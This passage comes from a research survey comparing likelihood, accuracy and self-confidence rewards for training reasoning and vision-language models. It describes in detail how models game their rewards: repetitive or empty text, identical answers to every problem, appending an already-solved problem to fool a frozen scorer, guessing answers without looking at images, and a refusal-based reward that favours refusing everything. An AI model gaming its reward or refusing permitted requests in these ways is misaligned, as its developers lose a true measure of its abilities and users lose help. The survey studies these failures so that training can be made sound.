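| Llama, NuminaProof | 3.62 (474) | 3.62 (470) | 3.04 (9) | 3.04 (34) | 3.04 (5) |
| Qwen, NuminaProof | 3.27 (226) | 3.27 (225) | 2.77 (5) | 2.78 (14) | 2.77 (5) |
| Llama, Alpaca | 3.85 (134) | 4.84 (59) | 2.56 (14) | 2.57 (15) | 2.56 (5) |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 4.04 (84) | 3.66 (17) | 2.44 (17) | 2.45 (17) | 2.44 (5) |

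The models learned nothing about proofs from the probability reward. If each token of a 200-token proof has a probability of one third, the whole proof has a probability of about $10^{-95}$, and the differences between attempts are just as tiny. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives the same reason for preferring log-probabilities when reference answers are long. The average-probability reward avoids this problem because it doesn't multiply the token probabilities. Its perplexities were within 0.03 of the log-likelihood reward's.

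The log-likelihood reward matched fine-tuning, but by then the models had almost stopped reasoning. The reinforcement term had little reasoning left to improve, so most of the learning came from the supervised term and the method had in effect become fine-tuning.

These experiments measured only likelihood, so they don't show whether the trained models write correct proofs. On the mathematics problems, fine-tuning without reasoning produced good likelihoods and poor accuracy, and the same could be true of proofs. Likelihood is also a poor guide to the quality of long text because a model can raise it by repeating itself, as *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) found.

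### Why the reasoning disappears

Kwiatkowski and colleagues looked for the cause in the untrained Llama model. They generated 1,000 reasoning attempts for each of 100 NuminaProof problems and 100 MATH problems, then compared the length of the reasoning with the log-likelihood of the reference answer. Within a problem, longer reasoning tended to go with a lower log-likelihood, although pooling all the NuminaProof attempts gave a slightly positive correlation. RLOO compares only attempts at the same problem, so early training pushes the model towards shorter reasoning.

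With plain probability on MATH, the correlation within problems was slightly positive, and the probability reward didn't shorten the reasoning. The log-likelihood reward did shorten reasoning on the mathematics problems early in training, but the length then recovered.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues have no complete explanation for why reasoning length never recovered on long answers. One possibility is that long reasoning takes longer to train, because a single reward gives little information about which of several hundred tokens helped. They note that this doesn't explain why the probability reward causes no dip on mathematics problems, and that it suggests penalising short reasoning should help, which it didn't. Another possibility is that a model can reason in its internal layers while writing a long answer, but a short answer gives it too few tokens for this. They left this idea for future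 work.

They did try to keep the reasoning alive. One method was a stronger KL penalty. Another was a penalty for every token by which the reasoning fell short of a threshold, which they set at values from 100 to 500 tokens:

$$R_{\text{length}}(z) = r \cdot \min(|z| - l_0,\ 0)$$

Here $|z|$ is the length of the reasoning, $l_0$ is the threshold and $r$ is the penalty per missing token. Both methods preserved the reasoning but made the reference answers less likely.

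The untrained model gave reference answers a higher likelihood directly after the question than after its own reasoning, so the researchers also tried a warm start, first training the model to produce reference answers after reasoning it had already generated. After reinforcement learning, the reasoning remained at about 100 to 200 tokens, but the likelihood of reference answers only matched that from fine-tuning, so the reasoning brought no measurable benefit.

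### Would longer training help?

Tang and colleagues reached a more hopeful result on proofs from the same source. With Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, JEPO gave unseen proofs a higher likelihood than fine-tuning did, both after the same number of passes through the data and at the end of training. They describe the reasoning as a high-level outline of the proof, so it evidently hadn't vanished. When they removed the supervised term from JEPO, likelihood levelled off at a lower value.

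Kwiatkowski and colleagues attribute the difference to training. Tang and colleagues trained for about ten times as long, with 64 or 128 problems per update instead of eight and a learning rate 25 times lower. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing one factor at a time. Tang and colleagues also used larger models, a small KL penalty and a heavy penalty for badly formatted responses. Comparing methods by passes through the data favours JEPO, because it generates four lines of reasoning for every proof and so uses more computation per pass. Tang and colleagues' improvement is also in likelihood, and they didn't grade any generated proofs.

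### The quality of the checker

An accuracy reward can be no more reliable than the program that checks the answers. Yu and colleagues compared their average-probability reward, RLPR, with an accuracy reward based on hand-written rules. They trained on 77,000 questions from many subjects, excluding mathematics, and sampled the test answers. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks was higher with RLPR than with the rules for all three models: 53.6% versus 52.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, 42.3% versus 38.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 26.0% versus 25.3% for Gemma-2-2B.

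These results conflict with Kwiatkowski and colleagues' finding that average probability scored 3 to 10 points lower than the accuracy reward when answers were sampled. Both teams sampled Qwen's answers at a temperature of 1, so decoding doesn't explain the conflict. The most likely explanation is that Yu and colleagues' rules often rejected correct answers. Yu and colleagues had people mark a sample of responses, then measured how often each reward scored a correct response above an incorrect one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The rules scored 0.95 on mathematics but 0.61 on general questions. A trained verifier model scored 0.92 and 0.69, and average probability did better than the verifier on both.

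The training methods also differ. Yu and colleagues discard questions on which all attempts earn similar rewards. They reinforce the model's answer as well as its reasoning. Reinforcing the answer may concentrate probability on it, which would help when the model samples.

Results from Tang and colleagues also suggest that which reward does better depends on the checker. A program couldn't reliably check at least 40% of the answers in their Numina data. JEPO did slightly better than the accuracy reward on those questions when a large language model judged the answers, while training with the accuracy reward brought slightly faster improvement when the checking program did the scoring. Using the accuracy reward when at least one attempt was right, and JEPO otherwise, did about as well as the better method on each measure.

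Yu and colleagues average token probabilities so that one unlikely word doesn't dominate the reward. When they replaced the average with a reward based on the product, accuracy fell from 55.4% to 33.5% on TheoremQA and from 56.5% to 34.2% on Minerva, two tests of mathematical and scientific reasoning. This was worse than the untrained model, which scored 41.4% and 37.6%. Yu and colleagues don't report the likelihoods from that run, so the model may have failed to learn rather than over-optimised the reward.

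Zhou and colleagues' VeriFree also rewards a product of token probabilities, yet it scored 47.6% and 49.0% on the same tests when Yu and colleagues reproduced it. It probably avoids the problem because Zhou and colleagues train only on answers shorter than seven tokens.

Zhou and colleagues compared VeriFree with a reward from a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier model, using greedy decoding on multiple-choice tests. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, VeriFree scored 46.9%, 63.5% and 67.2% with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, while the verifier reward scored 47.0%, 63.0% and 65.9%. As training progressed, the largest model's accuracy and the average probability of the reference answer rose together, with a correlation of 0.82. This correlation is reassuring, but any two quantities that both rise during training will tend to be correlated.

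*GeneralThinker* compares accuracy and log-likelihood rewards under closely matched conditions. Both runs trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same 21,204 questions and used greedy decoding at test time. They were nearly tied on mathematics and science, at 31.48% and 31.49%, which agrees with Kwiatkowski and colleagues' greedy results. Log-likelihood did better on all four general tests, averaging 36.4% against 34.6% for the accuracy reward. This lead may again reflect weaker checking, since the accuracy reward required an exact match and the training data included open-ended questions.

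The full *GeneralThinker* method also credits some parts of the reasoning more than others. It compares each token's probability when the model is given the answer with its probability under the starting model without the answer. Adding this signal without limits lowered the general average from 36.4% to 34.3%. Limiting the signal's size and preventing it from reversing the direction of an update raised the averages to 34.0% on mathematics and science and 37.0% on general tests. More than half of the improvement on mathematics and science came from AMC23, where each question is worth 2.5 points, so a rise from 20% to 30% means four more correct answers.

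There is little evidence on how model size affects the choice of reward. VeriFree's lead on MMLU-Pro grew with model size, but it never exceeded 1.3 points, and Zhou and colleagues report no repeated runs. With a 70-billion-parameter model, JEPO finished modestly ahead of the accuracy reward on MATH, at about 70%. *GeneralThinker* also reports results for models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, but only for its full method, so those results don't show whether the two rewards also tie at those sizes.

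## What goes wrong when a model learns to raise the likelihood score itself?

Kwiatkowski and colleagues' rewards measure the likelihood of a reference answer, which the model can't change. Other training methods reward the likelihood of text the model itself produces, so the model can raise its reward by writing text that is easy to predict.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* provides the clearest example. It trains models on requests with added constraints, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. A program checks the constraints but not whether the response answers the request. Models trained on these checks alone often learned to meet the constraints while saying almost nothing. One model, asked to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times, wrote only "config".

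The researchers looked for a reward that would also favour good answers. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a response $y$ given a request $x$ and constraints $c$ satisfies

$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(c \mid x, y)\; p(y \mid x)$$

The program covers the first factor, which is whether the response meets the constraints. The second is how likely the response would be if the request came alone. The researchers first added this factor directly, as a bonus for any response that met at least one constraint:

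$$r = v + \alpha\, e^{\ell}$$

Here $v$ is the share of constraints met, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and $\ell$ is the response's average log-likelihood per token. A frozen copy of the model from before training computes $\ell$ for the response given only the request.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-1.7B, including CALIF, the remedy described below. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded response quality from 1 to 10.

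| Training | Constraint score | Response quality | Average log-likelihood | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraint checks only | 41.4 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Checks plus direct bonus | 36.8 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

The bonus raised likelihood from −1.50 to −0.68, but quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The responses became long and repetitive. Only 18% of their pairs of adjacent tokens were distinct, compared with 71% before training. The bonus doesn't account for the whole drop in quality, because the constraint checks alone had already reduced it to 2.16. Without the bonus, the problem was that responses were too short.

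Repetition scores well because a language model assigns high probability to a phrase that has already appeared several times. Suppose a 50-token answer has an average log-likelihood $\ell$ of −1.5. Adding 150 tokens of repeated text, each with a probability of 0.95, raises $\ell$ to −0.41 and $e^{\ell}$ from 0.22 to 0.66 without improving the original answer.

The bonus was at most 0.1, while meeting every constraint earned 1. GRPO's rescaling may explain why such a small bonus mattered so much, since the rewards of attempts that meet the same number of constraints differ only by the bonus.

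### Paying for likelihood only within a band

CALIF, short for calibrated likelihood for instruction following, limits how much likelihood a response can profitably have. Before training, the starting model writes one response to the request with its constraints and another to the request alone. The frozen model scores both given the request alone, which produces a lower limit $\ell_0$ and an upper limit $\ell_1$. The reward is then

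$$r = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[v > 0] & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the limits are −2.0 and −1.0 and a response meets every constraint. It earns 1.1 if its average log-likelihood is −1.5, 1.0 if it is −2.5, and nothing if it is −0.7. Text that is more predictable than the model's ordinary answer therefore loses even the reward for meeting the constraints. (If the lower limit happens to exceed the upper one, CALIF drops the bonus and keeps only the ceiling.)

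Across five setups with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, CALIF raised the average constraint score from 27.0 to 34.6, and quality stayed about the same, going from 4.51 to 4.59. Training on the checks alone raised the constraint score to 44.9 but cut quality to 2.96, so CALIF achieved a little over two-fifths of that constraint gain without the loss of quality. On three broader tests of instruction following, CALIF beat the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on the checks alone beat them in 14.

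The two limits prevent different failures. On Qwen3-1.7B, removing the upper limit lengthened responses to 780 tokens and lowered quality to 3.51, while removing the lower limit shortened responses to 106 tokens and lowered quality to 2.16. Without CALIF, a strong enough KL penalty also preserved quality, but the constraint score rose by less than a point.

The ceiling depends on the starting model already answering plain requests well. If it doesn't, a better answer might also be more likely, and CALIF would give that answer no reward.

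### Why total likelihood favours short text

Averaging the likelihood score over tokens rewards repetition. Multiplying the token probabilities, or adding their logarithms, favours short text because each extra token can only lower the total.

Machine translation provided an early example. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) built a search procedure that always finds a translation model's most likely output. On a standard English-German test set, the model's most likely translation was empty for more than half the sentences.

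An empty translation consists of only the token that ends the output. If the model gives that token a probability of 0.001 at the start, the empty translation has a higher likelihood than a 20-token translation whose tokens each have a probability of 0.7, since 0.7²⁰ is about 0.0008.

Search alone exposed the problem, since nobody had trained the model to produce likely outputs of its own. Ordinary translation systems use beam search, which keeps a limited number of promising partial translations. Even with 100 candidates, it failed to find the model's most likely output for most sentences. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that these systems worked well only because their search was imperfect.

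*Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) traces part of the problem to label smoothing, a training technique that lowers the probability of each correct token by about five percentage points. Even an otherwise perfect 30-token translation would then have a probability of only 0.95 to the thirtieth power, or 0.21. An empty translation has just one token, so its length barely lowers its probability.

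### Rewarding confidence and agreement

Several recent methods drop the reference answer and reward a model only for being confident or consistent. They often work well at first. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use a reward called self-certainty:

$$r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\|\, p_t)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the output, $p_t$ is the model's distribution over the next token and $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The reward is high when the model strongly prefers some tokens to others. After ten training steps, it had raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on mathematics problems from 54.4% to 61.8%, while an accuracy reward had raised it to 59.6%. By the end of training the accuracy reward was ahead, at 63.6% compared with 61.2%.

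In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded agreement instead. Their model answered each problem 32 times, and every answer that matched the most common one earned a reward of 1. On two of three training sets, the model's peak accuracy on new problems matched that of a model trained with reference answers. On the third, a set of about 17,000 competition problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the agreement reward jumped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random tokens followed by almost the same final answer to every problem, which maximizes the reward because identical answers always agree.

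*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) compared five rewards of this kind on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and found the same rise and fall. How training failed depended on the reward formula. Rewarding the probability of the whole output made responses very short, while rewarding its average log-probability led to repetition, as the direct likelihood bonus had. Self-certainty and majority voting deteriorated more slowly. Even when the most stable settings found were combined, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

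### Sharpening what the model already knows

He and colleagues argue that all these rewards sharpen the model's existing preferences. Under majority voting with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, let $p$ be the share of probability on the most common answer. The best policy for one round of training gives that answer

$$p' = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{p\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $\beta$ at 1, an answer's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93 over three rounds, whether the answer is right or wrong. These figures assume that each round's penalty is measured from the latest policy. If the penalty were measured from the original model, the probability would stop at 0.64, but at the strength Shafayat and colleagues used, 0.001, it could come extremely close to 1.

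Sharpening can explain the early gains. Suppose a model's most common answer is right on 60% of problems but makes up only half of its samples on each problem. Its sampled accuracy is then below 50%, and complete sharpening would raise it to 60%. Sharpening can't raise accuracy any further because the model has learned no new answers. When He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, its greedy answer stayed right or wrong on 22 of them, changed from wrong to right on two, and changed from right to wrong on one.

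Whether rewards of this kind help depends heavily on the starting model. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that Qwen models with extensive mathematical pretraining improved under such rewards, but Llama models did not. A Llama model did benefit after they gave it more mathematical pretraining and trained it on examples of explicit reasoning.

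Sharpening the model's answers to each problem separately would make accuracy level off, and the model would still give different answers to different problems. That doesn't explain the later collapse, which also depends on the number of training problems. Over 600 steps, He and colleagues saw stable training with 32 or 128 problems and a collapse with 512 or more. In one run with 32 problems, the majority vote was wrong on almost all of them, yet the model still improved on other competition problems.

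Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation. In Ding's simplified model, every problem has two possible answers. The preference between them has one part specific to the problem and another that all problems share, such as a general liking for a particular number. With $N$ problems, each specific part receives only $1/N$ of the training signal, while the shared part collects the signal from all of them. More problems therefore slow down the sharpening of individual answers and give a small shared bias more time to take over. Collapse should begin at roughly

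$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\, G}$$

problems, where $\delta$ is the size of the initial shared bias, $\lambda$ measures how strongly the shared part affects each problem, and $G$ is smaller for models that start out more confident. Doubling $\lambda$ cuts the threshold to about a quarter, and a more confident model can train on more problems before it collapses.

Ding tested the idea on a small Transformer. Removing the shared part prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought the collapse back. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but developers can't yet use the theory to predict whether a particular run will fail. Predictions made from the network's state before training were no more accurate than always predicting collapse.

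### Confidence rewards for questions about images

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes MM-UPT, which extends agreement rewards to visual tasks by applying majority voting to questions about images. The paper notes that even the safeguarded versions of agreement-reward methods depend on the model's own answers. In the comparison that Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report in *DUEL*, MM-UPT raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy on eight visual tests only from 64.6% to 65.1%.

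Qiu and colleagues' own method reached 66.0% by combining likelihood with a check on correctness. One copy of the model writes a true claim about an image and a slightly altered false one, and a second copy judges both. The second copy's reward is

$$r = s \cdot (-\ell)$$

where $s$ is 1 if the verdict is correct and −1 if it isn't, and $\ell$ is the average log-likelihood of the text that the second copy wrote. Qiu and colleagues say that this favours confident correct answers and penalises confident errors, but the printed formula does the opposite. Because $\ell$ is negative, a correct response earns 0.2 if its average log-likelihood is −0.2 and 1.0 if it is −1.0. Wrong responses with the same likelihoods lose 0.2 and 1.0, so the more confident error costs less.

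Replacing this reward with a plain 1 or −1 lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 0.8 points on the eight tests, a small effect given that repeated evaluations varied by 0.2 to 0.5 points. The check is also weaker than a human label because it assumes that the claims the first copy meant to be true are true.

### What a reference answer prevents

Rewarding the likelihood of the reference answer removes some of these shortcuts, because the model can't shorten that answer or fill it with repetition. It also penalizes confidence in a wrong answer. If the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.99 and the reference answer 0.01, a log-probability reward for its own wrong answer is −0.01, close to the maximum of 0, while the log-likelihood reward for the reference answer is −4.6.

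The model still controls its reasoning, so it could state an answer at the start and then merely repeat or defend it. This would make the same answer easy to predict at the end. The model can't see the reference answer while it reasons, so this raises the score only if it guesses correctly or has memorised the answer during earlier passes through the data. Rahman and colleagues observed something similar in Llama models trained with accuracy rewards. The models quickly reached near-perfect training scores with reasoning that didn't support their answers.

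The table separates the shortcuts that researchers have observed from those that remain possibilities.

| What the reward measures | Shortcut | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood of the model's own text | Repetition | Observed |
| Total probability of the model's own text | Very short responses | Observed |
| Agreement among the model's own answers | The same answer to every problem | Observed |
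| Confidence in the model's own text, judged by a frozen scorer | Adding an easy problem that is already solved | Observed |
| Likelihood of the reference answer, judged by the policy | Dropping the reasoning | Observed with long answers |
| Likelihood of the reference answer, judged by the policy | Stating a guessed or memorised answer early in the reasoning | Possible |
| Likelihood of the reference answer, judged by a frozen scorer | Exploiting the scorer's quirks | Possible |
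| Likelihood of the correct object, judged by a listener that trains with the speaker | Messages that work only for familiar objects | Observed |

### Should the scorer stay fixed?

Zhao and colleagues compared two versions of self-certainty as a reward. In one, a frozen copy of the starting model computed the reward. After about 100 updates, the trained model learned to add another problem, already solved, to the end of its answer. This extra text was easy for the frozen copy to predict, so the reward rose. Responses suddenly became much longer and accuracy collapsed.

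In the other version, the model's current weights computed the reward, and training stayed stable. Zhao and colleagues conclude that updating the scorer prevents this kind of exploitation. Longer experiments by He and colleagues suggest that it only delays it, since their models also scored themselves with current weights and eventually lost accuracy.

Chang and colleagues' frame selector can't write text, so it has fewer ways to exploit its frozen scorer, and their transfer tests showed little sign of exploitation. A video generator has much more freedom because it controls every pixel. In *Token-Level Video Reinforcement Learning*, training against a small scorer produced worse videos. Exploitation could explain this result, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

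A scorer that trains together with the policy creates another problem, which Rita and colleagues studied in their speaker and listener games. The objects had six attributes with ten possible values each, which makes a million combinations, and the players trained on only 4,000 of them. The players' shared loss, the negative log-likelihood of the correct object, splits into two parts:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \rho(x \mid m)\right] = H(X \mid M) + \mathbb{E}_m\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho^*(\cdot \mid m)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot \mid m)\big)\right]$$

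Here $\rho(x \mid m)$ is the probability that the listener gives object $x$ after message $m$, and $\rho^*$ is the best possible interpretation of the speaker's messages. The first part measures how ambiguous the messages are. The second measures how far the listener's interpretation is from the best one, and both players can reduce this gap by adapting to each other.

The speaker and listener learned to identify more than 99% of the training objects. The second part of the loss kept shrinking on those objects while it grew on new ones. Rita and colleagues then tested the speaker's language with a fresh listener, which recovered only 58% of the attributes of new objects. In another version of the game, they replaced the listener after every update to the speaker and stopped training each new listener before it overfitted. A fresh listener tested on the resulting language recovered 95% of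 the attributes. Because both tests used a fresh listener, the difference must come from the messages and not just from the original listener's habits.

Some adaptation to the listener helps, since generalisation fell by about 15 points when Rita and colleagues removed the second part from the speaker's objective. Adaptation did harm when the listener had memorised its training objects. The same pattern appeared in games with photographs, especially when data were scarce. With a hundredth of a collection of celebrity portraits, accuracy on new images was 39% with a continuously trained listener and 69% with listeners whose training stopped early. With the full collection, the scores were 94% and 97%. Rita and colleagues show that the same split of the loss applies to accuracy rewards, so replacing likelihood with accuracy wouldn't by itself stop the two players from overfitting to each other.

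## Is answer accuracy itself a safe target?

An accuracy reward measures whether the model's answer matches the stored one, but designers of visual question answering systems want the model to answer correctly because of what the picture shows. A model can match the stored answer without using the picture, or base its answer on the picture and still fail to match. Accuracy is therefore also a proxy, and training can widen the gap between it and the target.

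### Errors in the match

String matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the stored answer, such as "He is looking down" when the stored answer is "down". If two of eight attempts at a question match the stored answer, two are correct but worded differently, and four are wrong, GRPO gives the first two an advantage of 1.73 and the other six −0.58. Training therefore discourages the unmatched correct answers as strongly as the wrong ones. The harm is limited if the model simply learns the preferred wording. It is greater when the stored answer is wrong, because training then rewards the model for repeating the mistake.

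Looser matching lets wrong answers through. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a reward that includes up to 3 points for using the words of a reference response:

$$k = 3\sqrt{\frac{\text{reference words that appear in the response}}{\text{all reference words}}}$$

If the reference is "The liver is normal", the response "The liver is not normal" contains all four words and earns the full 3 points.

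### Guessing from the question

A model can match the reference answer exactly by guessing. In VQA datasets, most questions that ask whether something is in the picture have the answer "yes", so a model can do well on them by learning which answers usually follow which opening words. Researchers call these patterns language priors.

The VQA-CP dataset (CP stands for "changing priors") was an early attempt to penalise such guessing. It takes the questions from an existing dataset, VQA v2, sorted into 65 types by their first few words, and divides them between training and test so that the common answers to each type differ between the two. A model that learned in training to answer "yes" to questions with a certain opening would usually be wrong on the test set.

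Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found that most methods published for VQA-CP exploited how the dataset was built, with answer frequencies in the test set roughly the reverse of those in training. Suppose the answer is "yes" for 90% of training questions with a certain opening and "no" for 90% of test questions with the same opening. A program that guesses at random according to the reversed training frequencies will say "no" 90% of the time and be right 82% of the time.

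Teney and colleagues built several deliberately crude methods to show how far this could go. The table gives accuracy in percent. The second column is for 8,000 questions held out from the training data, and the others are for the VQA-CP test.

| Method | Familiar questions | Test, all | Test, yes/no | Test, number | Test, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trained model | 64.7 | 38.8 | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 |
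| Same model, top answer discarded | 30.9 | 40.6 | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 |
| Random guesses from reversed frequencies | 24.4 | 31.8 | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 |
| Trained model with random-image penalty | 54.2 | 55.4 | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 |
| Best published method overall | not reported | 52.0 | 72.6 | 31.1 | 47.0 |

The random guesser uses only the start of the question and no picture, but it beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions. It failed on the remaining questions, which have more than a thousand possible answers.

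The random-image penalty pairs training questions with unrelated pictures and lowers the probability the model gives to the correct answer for those pairs. It resembles methods that researchers had proposed seriously. With a strong penalty, the model beat the best published overall score but lost 10.5 points on familiar questions. A weaker penalty raised accuracy on the "other" questions from 44.0% to 46.0%, with a smaller loss on familiar questions. Teney and colleagues take this as a sign of some real improvement.

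Two common practices had hidden the problem. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so most researchers tuned their methods on the test set. They also checked performance on ordinary questions only after retraining on VQA v2, where "yes" and "no" are about equally common. After this retraining, the model with the strong penalty lost only 2.7 points. In this case researchers did the optimising by choosing methods and settings, but a training algorithm that receives only an accuracy score can find the same kind of shortcut.

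### Answering without a picture

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the pictures from six widely used benchmarks and asked four leading models the questions as if the pictures were still there. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy, and they tended to describe the missing pictures. The researchers also tested models on a separate set of 200 questions without images, and on average these models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time.

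The 70–80% figure includes lucky guesses. VQA-RAD, one of the six benchmarks, consists here of yes/no questions about medical scans, so a model with a normal accuracy of 75% would keep two-thirds of it by guessing at random. The results also vary by model. On MicroVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 44% correctly without images and 62% with them. Gemini 3 Pro answered 32% correctly without images and 69% with them, so images added 37 points. That result, from Asadi and colleagues' own counts, contradicts their statement that accuracy without images always exceeded the extra accuracy that images brought.

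Telling a model that the picture is missing can lead testers to underestimate how well it guesses. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to make its best guess, its accuracy fell in 23 of 30 subjects on MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level knowledge, and rose in five. They suggest that the model uses patterns in the questions when it answers as if the picture were there, and reasons more cautiously when it has been told the picture is missing. Benchmark designers who screen out guessable questions by asking a model to guess may therefore miss many of them.

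They also tried discarding every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image, which removed 77% of MicroVQA. Luck accounts for part of this, since at least one of three models guessing independently among five options would be right on 49% of questions. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining questions, below the 20% expected from guessing. The filter had removed every question it answered correctly without the image, so it gets a remaining question wrong whenever seeing the image doesn't change its answer.

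Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model that can't process images on the questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large collection about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it outperformed all the leading image-reading models they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A model trained on those questions with an accuracy reward could therefore earn most of the available reward from the text alone.

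How easily a model can guess the answers depends on how people write the questions. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), which introduces a dataset of questions about CT and MRI scans, tests several models without the images. They scored 11.5–33% on two older medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD and SLAKE, but only 2–10% on the new dataset's open-ended questions. On its multiple-choice questions they scored about 25%, the rate expected from random guessing.

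The *Mirage* experiment included Video-MME, a benchmark that Chang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues used to compare frame selectors. Guessing probably inflates their scores, but it can't easily explain why one selector beats another, because each comparison keeps the answering model and the questions the same.

### Accuracy training on medical images

*Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) tested whether training with an accuracy reward makes a model rely less on images. It compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B: one with no medical training, one trained on medical questions without images, and one trained on medical questions with images. Each version answered 100 questions from each of four benchmarks with the correct image, with a plain grey image, and with an image from another question. The table gives averages in percent.

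| Model | Correct image | Grey image | Wrong image | Answers that changed with the wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No medical training | 56.5 | 43.5 | 43.8 | 48.2 |
| Accuracy reward, text only | 56.2 | 44.8 | 45.8 | 50.0 |
| Accuracy reward, text and images | 58.8 | 46.2 | 48.8 | 39.8 |

Training with images raised accuracy by 2.3 points when the model saw the correct image and by 5.0 points when it saw the wrong one. With 400 questions, the 2.3-point gain could easily be chance. The difference between the two gains is much larger on PMC-VQA, the source of this model's training questions, where accuracy rose from 50% to 57% with correct images and from 25% to 44% with wrong ones. Much of what the model learned was evidently about the wording of the questions and answer options.

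Changed answers are harder to interpret. Zafar and colleagues describe an unchanged answer as one that ignores the image, but two different scans can both justify a "yes". On VQA-RAD, the model trained with images changed its answer on 29% of questions when given a wrong image, compared with 43% before medical training, while the accuracy gap between correct and wrong images grew from 9 to 17 points. If every change was between a right and a wrong answer, the correct image helped on about 23% of questions and hurt on 6%, compared with 26% and 17% before training. The trained model may therefore still use the scans, even though its answers change less often.

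The most quotable result, which is also the weakest, comes from PathVQA, a set of questions about tissue samples. The model trained only on text scored 56% with correct images and 65% with wrong ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 21 points in favour of the wrong images to 5 points in favour of the correct ones, so the model may not really have done better with the wrong images.

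Responses from all three models often read as though they were based on the image. When a response from the model trained with images included a visual claim, the answer stayed the same with the wrong image 61% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the version without medical training. In one example, Zafar and colleagues asked whether a liver was normal and replaced the abdominal scan with a chest X-ray. The response from the model trained on text stated that a chest X-ray doesn't show the liver in detail, but also that the liver looked normal.

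A likelihood reward would not remove this shortcut, because an answer that is predictable from the question also has a high likelihood. A frame selector is less exposed to the shortcut than a model that writes its own answers, which can learn to guess better from the question alone. If the question alone determines the fixed model's prediction, every set of frames earns the same reward, so the selector learns nothing from that question.

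### A reward that favours refusal

Yao and colleagues studied reward hacking on questions where the model must decide whether to answer or refuse. They trained four sizes of Qwen3-VL, from 2 to 32 billion parameters, on harmless and risky requests about images. Each model learned first from example responses, then through reinforcement learning with GRPO on 649 questions. The main test used 320 other questions.

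They call their simplest reward "outcome-only", which makes it sound like an accuracy reward. It actually checks for stock phrases of refusal, such as "I cannot", and gives points according to a label for the question's risk:

| Question | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

The reward doesn't compare the response with the image or a reference answer. Any answer to a harmless question earns 1.5 points, even if it is false. The resulting hacking rates are therefore weak evidence about rewards that check correctness.

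The points also favour refusal when the model is unsure. If a question has a probability $p$ of being risky, the expected score is $4.5p - 1.5$ for refusing and $1.5 - 4.5p$ for answering, so refusing scores higher when $p$ exceeds one third. Risky questions made up 36% of the training set, so a model that could not tell which questions were risky would score better by refusing everything.

GRPO should cancel much of this imbalance because it rescales rewards separately for each question, but it also magnifies small differences. When all eight attempts answer a harmless question, their rewards differ mainly because of a penalty of 0.01 per word, so training favours short answers, although responses of more than five words get a bonus of 0.1. Some of the failures under this reward may therefore have been empty answers rather than refusals.

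The second reward, "answer-aware", adds the word-matching score described earlier. A third also adds points for mentioning anything on a list of objects in the image and subtracts points for words found in neither the list nor the reference.

A larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged the results. It saw the image, the question, the risk label and a reference response. Yao and colleagues derived four measures from its judgements:

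- The reward hacking rate is the share of responses that the judge considers hacking, such as unnecessary refusals and generic answers.
- The newly rewarded failure rate is the same share among responses that earn more reward than the model's response before reinforcement learning.
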